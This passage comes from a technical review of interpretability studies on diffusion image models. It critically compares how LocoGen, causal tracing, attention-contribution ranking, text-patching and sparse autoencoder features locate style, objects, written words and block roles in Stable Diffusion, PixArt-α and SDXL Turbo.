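Basu and colleagues selected the window with the lowest score, because withholding the content there removed the most of it. The replacement prompt was "a painting" for an artist's style and "a dog" for Snoopy. They also looked for the layers where facts take effect, such as who is president of the United States. For facts, the replacement prompt named the correct person, and they selected the window whose pictures matched that name best.

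LocoGen searches only adjacent layers, which keeps the search small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so only 15 of the 120 possible pairs are adjacent. SDXL has 70, so only 68 of the 54,740 possible sets of three are adjacent. But LocoGen can't find two layers that work together from opposite ends of the network unless it widens the window to include everything between them.

In principle, $m$ is the smallest window size at which some window meets a CLIP threshold. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the published evidence is a curve for Van Gogh's style, using windows of one to nine layers that all start at layer 8. The score levels off after two layers, so Basu and colleagues use $m=2$. However, because the starting layer is fixed, the curve alone doesn't rule out that a single layer elsewhere would meet the threshold.

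With $m=2$, the best window for style started at layer 8, and the best windows for objects and facts both started at layer 6. It is hard to tell which layers these are because the appendix lists 32 numbered items for this model, counting each layer's key and value matrices separately, but elsewhere refers to 16 layers. The table shows which layers the numbers could refer to, naming each layer by its path, level and position.

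| Way of counting | Window at 6 (objects, facts) | Window at 8 (style) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, from one | down.2.1 and middle | up.1.0 and up.1.1 |
| 16 layers, from zero | middle and up.1.0 | up.1.1 and up.1.2 |
| 32 matrices, from zero | down.1.1 only | down.2.0 only |

The layers seem most likely to be numbered 1 to 16, because only then does the range from layer 8 to the end contain exactly nine layers, as in the curve for style. But it would be safer to try all three numberings before reusing the locations. If the usual reading of "layer" is right, the window for objects includes the middle cross-attention layer, which causal tracing had picked out for actions.

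Five people checked the located layers on 132 pairs of pictures from four models. They compared the original with the altered version and rated the change from 1 (content still there) to 5 (content completely removed or replaced). Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts every rating above 1. The distribution is more informative:

| Content | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 |
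|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 63.61% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 81.11% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Facts | 100.00% | 95.83% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

Raters nearly always saw some loss of style, but seldom a complete loss. This supports the claim that the located layers influence style, but gives much less support to the claim that they account for it. The study also reports no ratings for windows elsewhere in the network, so readers can't tell how often raters would have given a 2 if layers outside the located ones had received the other prompt.

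Basu and colleagues also looked inside the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the key and value outputs for prompts with and without an artist's name, ranked the entries (which they call neurons) by how strongly they differed, and switched off the top ones. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons visibly weakened the style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, and the researchers suggest that the same neurons also carry other content.

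### How both answers can be right

According to the 2023 study, content is spread across the U-Net and cross-attention hardly matters, but in the 2024 study, two adjacent cross-attention layers control an artist's style. The model version is unlikely to explain the difference. The original experiments used version 1.4 and the 2024 paper refers to causal tracing on version 1.5, but both papers list the same 16 cross-attention layers.

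One reason for the disagreement is that restoring a layer and withholding a prompt from that same layer are different tests. In an example with two layers, A and B, $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the corresponding layer has the artist's name and 0 if it doesn't. Causal tracing starts with the name in neither layer and restores it to one, while LocoGen, with a window of one layer, starts with the name in both and removes it from one. The table shows how each intervention on A changes a style score that ranges from 0 to 10.

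| How the layers combine | Score | Restore A | Withhold from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $10\max(a,b)$ | 0 to 10 | 10 to 10 |
| Both are needed | $10\min(a,b)$ | 0 to 0 | 10 to 0 |
| They add up | $5a+5b$ | 0 to 5 | 10 to 5 |

Restoration picks up a layer that can do the job alone and misses one that needs a partner. Withholding does the reverse. If style in Stable Diffusion depends on two cross-attention layers together, restoring either of them would achieve little, because the other one would still be working from a noisy caption, but withholding the artist from both would remove the style. Both studies could then have measured correctly. (Whether the layers really combine like this is a guess, since neither study restored cross-attention layers in pairs.)

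The two methods also test different sets of layers. Causal tracing covered 70 single layers of four kinds. LocoGen covered only windows of cross-attention layers, because it works by swapping the prompt, and ResNet and self-attention layers don't take the prompt as input. It would have pointed to a cross-attention window even if ResNet layers did most of the processing that produces brushstrokes. LocoGen locates where the prompt's mention of Van Gogh takes effect, and the layers that then produce the brushstrokes could be anywhere downstream.

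Another reason is that a restored layer can pass on features it may not have helped produce. It receives values computed during the clean run, which after a few denoising steps already contains a half-finished Van Gogh.

The first self-attention layer is the clearest case because it runs before any cross-attention layer in each pass through the network, so no text has yet reached the image in that pass. Its clean values can contain Van Gogh's style only because other layers added the style to the picture at earlier steps. At the first step, if both runs start from the same noise, its clean and corrupted values are identical, so restoring the clean ones changes nothing. Basu and colleagues describe this layer as storing knowledge of style. The experiment shows that its values can carry style into the picture, but the words "Van Gogh" can't first take effect there.

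A modified experiment would remove this leak. At each step, the researcher would run the clean caption on the restored run's half-finished picture and copy the layer's values from that pass. The copied values would then contain what the clean caption adds to the current picture, without features from a different one. For a cross-attention layer, this amounts to a prompt swap in reverse, where one layer gets the clean caption and all the others get the corrupted one. Running this experiment on single layers and adjacent pairs of every kind would put the two studies' results on the same scale.

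For now, it seems best to describe each result by the test that produced it. "Restoring this layer brought the style back" and "withholding the artist's name from these layers weakened the style" are both well supported, but "style is stored here" is a stronger claim than either test supports.

### Ranking blocks by attention contribution

Swapping prompts in every window takes a separate set of pictures for each window. Zarei and colleagues avoid most of this work in diffusion transformers by measuring how much the words of interest add to the image at each block during normal generation. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, this attention contribution is

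$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o\Big\|_2$$

The sum runs over the $H$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. In each head, $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the value vector, and $W^h_o$ converts their product into a vector that is added to the image token. The double bars denote the length of that vector.

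This is better than looking at attention weights alone, because a token that receives less attention can contribute more. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a converted value of length 2 contributes 1, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a converted value of length 20 contributes 2. Signals from different heads can also cancel, and the formula accounts for this by adding them before measuring the length.

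To locate Batman, for example, Zarei and colleagues generate pictures from prompts that mention him and compute the contribution of his tokens at every block. They average over image tokens, seeds and prompts, rank the blocks, and keep the top $K$, which need not be adjacent. The ranking only measures contribution, so the causal evidence comes from a prompt swap that tests the selection on a separate set of prompts, giving those $K$ blocks "a character" in place of "the Batman".

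The swap tests only the blocks that the ranking has already chosen, so it doesn't fully make up for the ranking's weaknesses. The ranking measures each block's contribution as a length, but a long addition to an even longer residual stream may change little, as noted earlier for update norms in FLUX. It also counts only the tokens that name the content, although a text encoder can spread a word's meaning over neighbouring tokens. Basu and colleagues attribute their failed edits in DeepFloyd to this spreading, since its T5 encoder lets every token draw on every other. PixArt-α also uses T5, so some of the information from "Van Gogh" may reach the model through tokens that the score doesn't count.

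Any ranking also has a top $K$, even if all blocks contribute about equally. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine how many blocks particular content needs, so they use the prompt swap and outside scores to find the number. It varies between models, kinds of content and even artists.

They compared their ranking at $K=6$ with the exhaustive search for style in PixArt-α mentioned earlier. That search covered 28 runs of six consecutive blocks, including the five that wrap around from the last block to the first. CSD in the table is their measure of stylistic similarity, so a lower score means that more of the style is gone.

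| Blocks that received the prompt without the style | CLIP | Drop | CSD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2255 | – | 0.8481 | – |
| best six consecutive blocks | 0.2023 | 0.0232 | 0.7669 | 0.0812 |
| top six by attention contribution | 0.2061 | 0.0194 | 0.7781 | 0.0700 |

The ranking achieved 84% of the best window's drop in CLIP and 86% of its drop in CSD, with about a twenty-eighth of the compute. These results make it a good first pass, but they are weaker evidence that the method finds the right blocks.

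The search was exhaustive only for consecutive blocks. It tried 28 of the 376,740 ways to choose six blocks out of 28, and a scattered set might beat the best window by a wide margin. The ranking's top six could include scattered blocks but still did worse than the best window, so they are not the best six by either score.

The comparison also lacks two reference points. The first is the score of a typical window. A drop of 0.0194 in CLIP would be excellent if six average blocks lowered it by 0.005, but unimpressive if they lowered it by 0.018. The search must have produced this score already, but the paper reports only the best window. The second is the score when all 28 blocks receive the prompt without the style. It would show how far the scores can fall, which readers need to know to work out what share of the style the six blocks account for.

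### The layers that spell words in pictures

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues studied a more sharply defined content, the written words in a picture, such as the lettering on a road sign. Words suit this kind of work because software can read them, so the score doesn't depend on a general impression of similarity. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), they used pairs of prompts that differ only in the word to be written and patched one attention layer at a time:

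1. Generate a picture from the target prompt, which contains the new word, and save the keys and values that layer $\ell$ computes from the text, $K_\ell^T$ and $V_\ell^T$.
2. Generate a picture from the source prompt, which contains the old word, but overwrite the layer's text keys and values with the saved ones.
3. Read the resulting picture with text-recognition software and compare the letters with both words.

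In SDXL, the patch amounts to swapping the prompt. It is more useful in Stable Diffusion 3, which, like FLUX, has no fixed text encoding to swap. The researchers chose simple text-recognition software because more capable vision-language models tended to infer the word from the scene when it was missing from the image.

The score is F1, which combines the share of recognised characters that belong to the intended word with the share of the word's characters that were recognised. Unrelated words usually share some letters, so a completely wrong word scores about 0.2 here, not zero. The table gives the layers that Staniszewski and colleagues located and the scores for both words before and after patching those layers.

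| Model | Located layers | Share of parameters | Old word, before and after | New word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55, 56 and 57 of 70 | 0.61% | 0.354, 0.194 | 0.206, 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 of 22 | 0.21% | 0.554, 0.260 | 0.244, 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 of 24 | 0.23% | 0.544, 0.266 | 0.231, 0.333 |

The old word disappears almost entirely in all three models, with its score falling close to that of an unrelated word. The new word doesn't always replace it. Because both words come from the same pool, the old word's original score is a fair estimate of what the new word could reach. The new word gets about 80% of the way there in SDXL and 75% in DeepFloyd, but only a third of the way in Stable Diffusion 3. Layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 therefore seems necessary for writing the requested word but far from sufficient. Staniszewski and colleagues describe this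 one layer as responsible for the text, which blurs the difference between necessary and sufficient.

When the target prompt described a different scene as well as a different word, patching these layers changed the word but not the scene. In SDXL, the CLIP similarity to the original scene was 0.727 without patching and 0.724 after patching in the other scene's prompt, and it changed equally little in the two other models. This result matters most for Stable Diffusion 3, where the saved text values have already mixed with the target picture and could have carried over parts of it.

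For SDXL, Staniszewski and colleagues patched increasingly large sets of layers, up to all 70, which provides the reference point that the PixArt-α comparison lacks. Pixel error measures how far the image departs from the original.

| Layers patched | New word, F1 | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 17.6 |
| 55–56 | 0.30 | 22.3 |
| 55–57 | 0.32 | 23.4 |
| 54–63 | 0.33 | 25.0 |
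| 30 layers | 0.34 | 53.8 |
| all 70 | 0.34 | 66.0 |

Changing the prompt in three layers gains 0.13 of the 0.15 points gained by changing it in every layer, with about a third of the pixel error. Of the four methods, this one gives the strongest evidence that a small set of layers accounts for most of a prompt's effect on one kind of content. Changing the prompt in layer 55 alone alters the picture noticeably but hardly produces the new word. Adding layer 56 produces it, but the table doesn't include layer 56 by itself, so it isn't clear whether both layers are needed.

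The statement that less than 1% of parameters influence the writing describes only where the choice of word reaches the image. SDXL's share is 15.7 million parameters, exactly the size of the key and value matrices that process the text in three of its large layers, with $2 \times 2048 \times 1280$ weights each. The count leaves out the rest of those layers and everything after them, although something has to turn the information into legible strokes. The search couldn't have found those other parts because it patched only text keys and values.

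The team also fine-tuned different groups of three SDXL layers to improve the model's spelling. The located group did clearly better than the others they tried, which is separate evidence for the location.

### What the prompt leaves open

Every prompt leaves some details to the model, such as the breed, pose, weather and camera angle in "a dog on a beach". None of the prompt-based searches is designed to find the layers that determine these details. LocoGen and the patching of text keys and values compare two prompts that differ in the content of interest, but here neither prompt mentions that content. Attention contribution is measured for a word in the prompt, and no word describes these details.

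Changing "a dog" to "a poodle" in the prompt would show where an explicit request for a poodle takes effect, but other layers may determine the breed when the prompt doesn't specify one.

A search limited to cross-attention could easily miss these layers. When two pictures are generated from the same prompt with different seeds, the difference between them must start from the noise, which every layer processes. Self-attention and ResNet layers are plausible places for a choice to become fixed, because they combine information across the image. The 2023 experiments also showed that these layers' values can carry an object through a network even when its later text is pure noise. Cross-attention may contribute too, since its output depends on the image as well as the text, and a word like "dog" probably brings typical breeds and settings with it.

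Causal tracing can be adapted to test this. A researcher would keep the prompt fixed, take one seed that produces a poodle and another that produces a Labrador, and copy one layer's values from the poodle run into the Labrador run, repeating the test for every kind of layer. The copying would have to start before the breed is visible in the half-finished picture and last for only a few steps. Otherwise the copied values would already show a poodle, and nearly any layer could appear to determine the breed.

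## Measuring what the chosen blocks do: four blocks of SDXL Turbo

To learn what happens inside the layers that respond to a prompt, a researcher has to break a block's update into parts and test what each part does to the picture. Surkov and colleagues did this for the four SDXL Turbo blocks they had picked by eye: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. They applied several of the same measurements to all four, so their study also shows whether a finding about one block holds for the other three.

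### Four dictionaries of features

The team generated pictures in a single step from 1.5 million captions and saved the update that each block made. Each update has one vector for every location in a 16 by 16 grid, so each block's autoencoder learned from 384 million vectors. The vectors have 1,280 numbers each, and each autoencoder has 5,120 features to describe them.

An autoencoder can use only $k$ of its features at each location. A larger $k$ reproduces the update more accurately but makes the description longer. The team used $k=10$ for the features it displays and discusses by name, and $k=160$, its most accurate setting, for the editing benchmark. The named features and the editing results therefore come from different dictionaries, and a feature in one may not have a counterpart in the other.

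The basic intervention adds a feature to a block's update at chosen locations:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block's normal update at location $(i,j)$, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is the direction of feature $\rho$, and $A_{ij}$ sets how much of the feature to add there, with negative values subtracting it. In the team's painting app, a user draws a mask over part of the picture and picks one strength for the whole mask, for instance to put tiger texture on a cat's face.

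The team adds the feature directly to the update and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. Changing one entry in the autoencoder's description and rebuilding the update from that would discard everything the description does not capture. With $k=10$, this missing part is between 26% and 41% of the variance, depending on the block.

A second intervention changes a feature in proportion to its existing activity $S^\rho_{ij}$:

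$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^\rho_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

The feature's total strength is then $(1+\beta)S^\rho_{ij}$, so $\beta=-1$ would remove it exactly. Setting $\beta=-6$, which Surkov and colleagues describe as turning a feature off, reverses the feature's contribution and makes it five times its original strength. An autoencoder of this kind never gives a feature a negative strength, so later blocks may rarely have received such an update. The effects show what a strong push on the feature can do, but its normal contribution may be much smaller.

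The third intervention tests a feature almost on its own. The team runs the model on an empty prompt and replaces the block's entire update with a single feature, at the same strength at every position in the grid. The other blocks keep running, so the image still contains whatever they produce without a prompt.

### Editing one picture with features from another

Displaying a few striking edits would not show how reliable the features are. To measure this, the team built RIEBench, a benchmark that moves features between two runs of the model. The prompts come from an existing image-editing benchmark, PIEBench, and each pair differs in one respect, such as a bunny in one prompt and a pig in the other. The procedure has five steps:

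1. Generate one picture from each prompt, starting from the same noise.
2. Outline the relevant object in both pictures with Grounded SAM2, a tool that finds whatever a text names.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's.
4. Run the bunny prompt again. During this run, add the features at the top of the ranking and subtract those at the bottom.
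5. Compare the new picture with the original bunny, using LPIPS, and with the pig prompt, using a CLIP score.

The benchmark uses four denoising steps, although the autoencoders had learned from one. The procedure varies a little with the type of edit. For a change of style there is no object to outline, so the team uses the whole picture. To delete an object, it compares features inside the object with features in the background of the same picture, then swaps one kind for the other within the outline. (For colour, material and background, the written procedure and the figure captions disagree about whether the added features keep their original positions. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this in the code.)

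The team took the first 50 examples of each type and kept the 296 in which both pictures showed everything described in the prompts and the outlines were right. The last column below gives the block that supplied the most features to each type.

| Edit type | Examples | A typical edit | Block selected most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | bunny to pig | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | put flowers in a woman's hair | up.0.0 |
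| Delete object | 43 | remove a lion's laptop | up.0.0 |
| Change content | 21 | calm face to laughing face | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | dog lying down to dog jumping | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | black raven to white raven | up.0.1 |
| Change material | 26 | man to robot | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | woods to city | up.0.1 |
| Change style | 47 | photograph to pixel art | up.0.1 |

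Filtering the examples was sensible, because an object can't be transferred if the model failed to draw it. But it means the results cover only edits that SDXL Turbo could already produce from a prompt and that the outlining tool could find.

The team compared moving the features with two alternatives. One moves individual feed-forward neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other is the crude steering baseline described earlier, which moves a block's whole update within the outline. For each method, moving more units or increasing their strength produces a curve of CLIP score against LPIPS distance. A good method reaches a high CLIP score for the new prompt at a low LPIPS distance from the original picture.

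In the preprint, Surkov and colleagues conclude from these curves that SAE features outperform neurons and steering in every edit type except object deletion. The advantage over neurons is more informative. A demonstration on EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, moves 1 to 64 features per edit but at least 1,000 neurons, so the autoencoder represents the relevant differences with far fewer units.

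Moving every active feature at normal strength would move the autoencoder's reconstruction of the whole update, which is what the steering baseline moves plus some reconstruction error. The features can therefore do better than the baseline only by leaving some things out, for instance by transferring the pig's snout without its lighting. Since the baseline also worked very well, much of the success comes from copying the right region of the right blocks.

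When the team tried to delete an object, such as a laptop, the object often appeared elsewhere in the picture instead. This is probably because the edited run still receives the original prompt, which mentions the object, while the intervention affects only the area within the object's original outline. The CLIP score is also a weak measure of deletion, since a picture of a lion at a table with a laptop still matches a prompt about a lion at a table quite well.

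A control that moved the same number of features at the same strength, but chose them at random from those active in the pig, would make the other results easier to judge. If random features also raised the CLIP score, less of the increase could be attributed to the ranking.

### How the four blocks differ

The benchmark pools features from all the blocks. Other measurements compare the blocks separately, and they already show clear differences within the selected set.

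*Specificity* is a proxy for whether a feature responds to one recognisable kind of picture. For each feature, the team took ten random images from the 5% that activated it most and averaged the CLIP similarity of every pair. The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and the pictures made by running one feature on an empty prompt. The colour score measures how far the pixels in a feature's active region differ from that region's average colour, so a low value means a more uniform colour. The last two rows give the variance that each $k=10$ autoencoder explains and the LPIPS distance when its reconstruction replaces the block's real update.

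| Measure | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, SAE features | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Specificity, neurons | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Texture score | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Colour distance (maximum 765) | 86.2 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 73.8 | 90.7 |
| Variance explained | 73.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 67.1% | – |
| LPIPS after reconstruction | 0.258 | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.145 | – |

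All four blocks score above the random baseline for specificity. Different pictures from the same prompt score 0.89, a rough upper reference. When scores are rescaled so that random pictures score 0 and pictures from one prompt score 1, the SAE features of down.2.1 score 0.59 and those of mid.0 score 0.41. The autoencoder improves on neurons by 0.11 in down.2.1 but by only 0.03 in mid.0. Generalising from down.2.1 alone would therefore overestimate how much the method helps in the middle block.

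Features within a block vary a lot around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in every block. If the scores were normally distributed, about a tenth of mid.0's features would be no more specific than random pictures, compared with about 3% in down.2.1.

Part of the gap may come from the measure. CLIP compares whole pictures, which suits a feature for kitchens better than one for necks or for the left edge of an object. Two pictures can both have a neck in the right place but nothing else in common. Cropping each picture to the region where the feature is active would make the comparison fairer, though it would not help much with features that respond to position.

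The texture scores are harder to interpret. Up.0.1 scores 0.20, higher than the 0.18 for a set of photographs of real textures, so the score evidently isn't a well-calibrated measure of texture. Up.0.0 scores as high as the photographs, but Surkov and colleagues found no connection between its empty-prompt pictures and the images that normally activate its features. The intervention itself may explain the high scores. It puts the same vector at every location, and a late block has few layers after it that could turn this uniform signal into a scene, so the result could look like a texture whatever the feature normally does.

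The colour measurement gives better support for a special role of up.0.1. Its distance is 73.8, compared with about 85 for each of the other three blocks. A tendency for small, compact regions to have more uniform colour would not explain this difference. According to EPFL's project page, features are active in compact areas in mid.0 and up.0.0, and in more scattered ones in down.2.1 and up.0.1. Such a tendency would therefore have lowered the distances for mid.0 and up.0.0 instead.

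The autoencoder misses 41% of the variance in mid.0 and only 26% in down.2.1, yet its error in down.2.1 changes the image more (an LPIPS of 0.258, against 0.163 for mid.0). The study doesn't discuss this difference. Later blocks seem to use what down.2.1 adds much more, or at least the part that the autoencoder misses.

### Where the effects appear in the picture

A feature could also affect either just the region where it is active or the whole picture. To test this, the team strengthened or reversed features in images that strongly activated them, using the values of $\beta$ in the table below. The team then measured the average change in pixel colour separately where the feature's activation was above its median for the image and where the feature was inactive.

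| Value of $\beta$ | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 125.0 / 26.8 |
| −5 | 124.2 / 94.4 | 39.4 / 18.5 | 77.7 / 23.7 | 73.1 / 16.4 |
| 5 | 101.4 / 78.7 | 33.2 / 15.2 | 63.6 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| 10 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

This table's caption contradicts the paper's text. According to the caption, the numbers in each pair are ordered outside/inside, which would mean that every block changes the picture more where its features are *inactive*. According to the text, features of up.0.0 and up.0.1 act more strongly inside the active area, which is possible only if the first number in each pair is the inside one.

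The text is more likely to be right. The intervention adds nothing where the feature is inactive, so any change there has to spread from elsewhere through later layers. It would be odd for this indirect effect to be two to five times as large as the direct one in both upsampling blocks. Still, it is worth checking the code before citing the table as evidence of local control.

With the numbers in that order, features of down.2.1 at $\beta=5$ change the active area 1.3 times as much as the area outside it. The ratio is 2.2 for mid.0, 2.7 for up.0.0 and 3.1 for up.0.1. Features of down.2.1 therefore alter much of the picture, while those of up.0.1 mostly alter the place where they are active. Features of mid.0 change the active area the least of the four at every strength, and at $\beta=5$ they change it about a third as much as those of down.2.1 do.

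All these values of $\beta$ are large. Setting $\beta=5$ gives six times the normal strength, and $\beta=-10$ gives minus nine times. The table therefore compares how the blocks respond to large changes in feature strength. Adding $\beta=-1$, which removes the features, would show how much they contribute during ordinary generation.

### From features to roles

Based on this evidence, Surkov and colleagues propose that when SDXL Turbo builds a picture, down.2.1 sets the composition, mid.0 adds low-level semantics, up.0.0 adds details that depend on the first two, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. They call this a preliminary hypothesis and say that the role of mid.0 remains less defined, though they think it encodes something more abstract, perhaps including where things are and how objects relate.

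The hypothesis draws heavily on a case study of one prompt, which described a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. The team examined the nine most active features in each block. In down.2.1, several features matched phrases in the prompt, with one responding to the sloth, two to the tuxedo and four to the party. Reversing the umbrella feature removed the umbrellas. In up.0.1, features controlled light, shadow and the animal's hair colour. In up.0.0, nearly all nine features were easy to name, with names such as buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw, but only six changed the picture as expected from their names.

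Nine features out of 5,120 are a small sample, and a busy party scene was bound to favour features for people and decorations. The team also displayed the first and last few features in each dictionary, regardless of prompt. This amounts to a random draw, because the features are initialised randomly and their order in the dictionary has no meaning. In down.2.1, the draw included features for eyewear, sneakers and yarn. This is good practice because it shows ordinary features as well as impressive ones.

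Some of the readable but weak features in mid.0 respond to position, such as the left border of an object. SDXL Turbo has no explicit signal for position at these locations, so the team checked that the network contains this information. A simple classifier could predict a location's row and column from the stream entering each of the four blocks, with an accuracy between 95.6% and 99.4%. Accuracy was similar for all four, so it doesn't distinguish mid.0 from the others. And because earlier blocks produce the stream entering a block, the result doesn't show that mid.0 computes position or that anything later uses it.

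The labels for the four blocks' roles are also not fully settled. In the conference slides, Surkov and colleagues label down.2.1 "Change style / add object" without mentioning composition, although the paper assigns style to up.0.1. Both labels have some basis. Down.2.1 contains features for cartoons and anime, which change how the whole picture looks, while up.0.1 contains features for tiger stripes and sunlight. "Style" covers both kinds of feature, so a claim about which block controls style is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

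### Causal scores for only one block

For down.2.1, the study goes further and tests whether a feature produces the thing it supposedly stands for. The team showed GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model from 2024, images that did and did not activate a feature and asked for a short caption. It then measured three things:

- *Accuracy of the caption.* The CLIP similarity between a caption and the images that most activate the feature averaged 0.21. Captions compared with random images scored 0.12, and captions compared with pictures generated from them scored 0.25.
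- *Causality.* The CLIP similarity between a caption and the picture made by that feature alone, on an empty prompt, averaged 0.19.
- *Sensitivity.* The team found the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption and generated pictures from them. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones. It covered more than 30% of the image in 27% of them, compared with 0.1% of random ones.

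The causal result is strong. GPT-4o never saw the empty-prompt pictures, so the match between captions and pictures can't come from the labelling. The score is just over halfway from the random baseline to the upper reference. A slightly better baseline would compare each caption with the empty-prompt pictures of *other* features, because these pictures may have a common look that affects CLIP.

Surkov and colleagues couldn't repeat the causality and sensitivity tests on the other three blocks because they found GPT-4o's captions for those blocks' features unsatisfactory. The causal score therefore exists only for the block they rank as the most interpretable, and the untested blocks would probably have given worse results. Quoting 0.19 as a result about "SDXL Turbo's features" would extend a finding from one block to at least three others on which the same method couldn't be used.

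GPT-4o failed to caption these features, but a newer model might do better, and so might people who can see exactly where a feature is active. The features could also be tested without captions. A person would see several images that activate a feature, then two edited pictures, one with that feature changed and one with a different feature from the same block changed. If people can identify the picture in which the first feature was changed more than half the time, that feature has an effect that matches what activates it. A hundred random features per block would be enough for a rough comparison.

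### Why selection counts do not measure importance

Surkov and colleagues counted how often RIEBench selected features from each block, to compare the blocks' importance for different edits. It selected features from up.0.1 most often for colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 most often for everything else. It selected few from mid.0 or down.2.1. The researchers take the result for mid.0 as a sign of low causal impact, but these counts can't show that.

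The score behind the ranking is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{src}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{src}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{tgt}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{tgt}_{\rho'}}$$

where $s^{src}_\rho$ is the average strength of feature $\rho$ inside the outline in the picture that supplies the features (the pig), and $s^{tgt}_\rho$ is its average strength inside the outline in the picture to be edited (the bunny). If a feature makes up 8% of all activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny, its score is 0.07. The team then ranks the features of all four blocks in one list. Nothing in the score depends on what happens to the finished picture.

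The effect of moving a feature is roughly the difference in its strength times the effect of each unit of strength. Suppose a feature in up.0.0 has a score of 0.05 and changes the picture by 1 per unit, while one in down.2.1 has a score of 0.01 and changes it by 10 per unit. Moving the second feature has twice the effect (0.10 compared with 0.05), but the ranking puts the first far ahead. The formula also favours blocks that describe the difference between two pictures with a few strong features over blocks that spread it across many weak ones, because the denominator, as written, covers only one block's features, which gives the strong features larger shares.

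This could explain why down.2.1 seemed powerful when Surkov and colleagues edited pictures by hand but rarely appeared in RIEBench, a contrast they call surprising. The benchmark's two runs start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so they will often have the same composition. If down.2.1 mainly sets the composition, its features will be about equally active in both runs and will get low scores, however much they matter. Similarly, Surkov and colleagues think up.0.0 does well on the benchmark because the paired prompts already provide the right context for its details.

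The shared composition can't be the whole explanation, though, because up.0.0 still led for changes of pose, and a dog lying down and a dog jumping differ in composition. There are only 20 examples of this type, so it would be worth looking at the individual pairs before revising the role of either block.

It is also hard to credit any one block, because RIEBench moves the selected features of all four blocks in the same run and scores only the final picture. A successful edit may have come entirely from the features of up.0.0, or it may also have needed a small contribution from mid.0, and the curves look the same in either case. They support the claim that features from these four blocks, used together, can carry out the edits.

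A straightforward way to separate the blocks' effects would be to repeat the benchmark with features from one block at a time, then with features from every block except one. These eight runs of 296 examples would produce 2,368 pictures for each combination of feature count and strength. The first four runs would show which blocks are sufficient for an edit, and the other four would show which are necessary. For a fair comparison, each run should use the best features from each included block, ranked by their effect on a separate set of pictures.

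### Which claims the study supports

In the published abstract, Surkov and colleagues claim that the learned features are interpretable, causally influence generation and reveal specialisation among the blocks. They don't claim that all 11 blocks are equally interpretable or that the four they studied account for the generated image. If the blocks have different roles, they will probably also differ in how easily one can interpret and control them.

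The four blocks provide very strong evidence that SDXL Turbo contains interpretable blocks. Down.2.1 alone would be enough to establish this, because it has a measured causal score, removing it has a visible effect, and many of its features have captions.

The claim about all four blocks holds fairly well for three of them. Up.0.0 and up.0.1 lack the caption-based scores, but their features respond to nameable things, and changing those features alters the picture, apparently in the right place. The claim is doubtful for mid.0. Many of its features are interpretable, and changing them strongly does alter some pixels, but nobody has yet described the alteration well enough for someone else to predict it. Mid.0's features are therefore interpretable and causal to some extent, but their causal effects may not be interpretable. The slides conclude that the "blocks show clear roles", but the list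 of roles beside this statement covers only the other three blocks.

Even the selected blocks are not uniform unless "a similar degree" is read loosely. Automatic captions were possible for only one of the four, and the effect of the same relative push on the active area was three times as large in the strongest block as in the weakest. The four blocks also seemed the most influential in the screen, so they are a poor basis for estimating an average over all 11.

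The team didn't test completeness, since they never ran the model with only the four blocks active or with all four updates replaced by their named features at once. Replacing just one block's update with its $k=10$ reconstruction changes the picture by an LPIPS of 0.15 to 0.26, so the named features don't fully account for the block they came from.

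## Testing the blocks that were left out

Surkov and colleagues analysed four of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks, so any claim about the whole network depends partly on the other seven. According to SDXL's public configuration, two of these seven (down.2.0 and up.0.2) have ten transformer layers each, the same number as every analysed block. The other five (down.1.0, down.1.1, up.1.0, up.1.1 and up.1.2) have two each.

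### What four blocks imply about eleven

Suppose that 80% of the features in the four analysed blocks are interpretable. (This figure is an illustration, not a measurement.) Let $f$ be the fraction of the network that the study covered, $p_A$ the interpretable share in the analysed set and $p_L$ the share in the left-out blocks. The share for the whole network is

$$p = f\,p_A + (1-f)\,p_L$$

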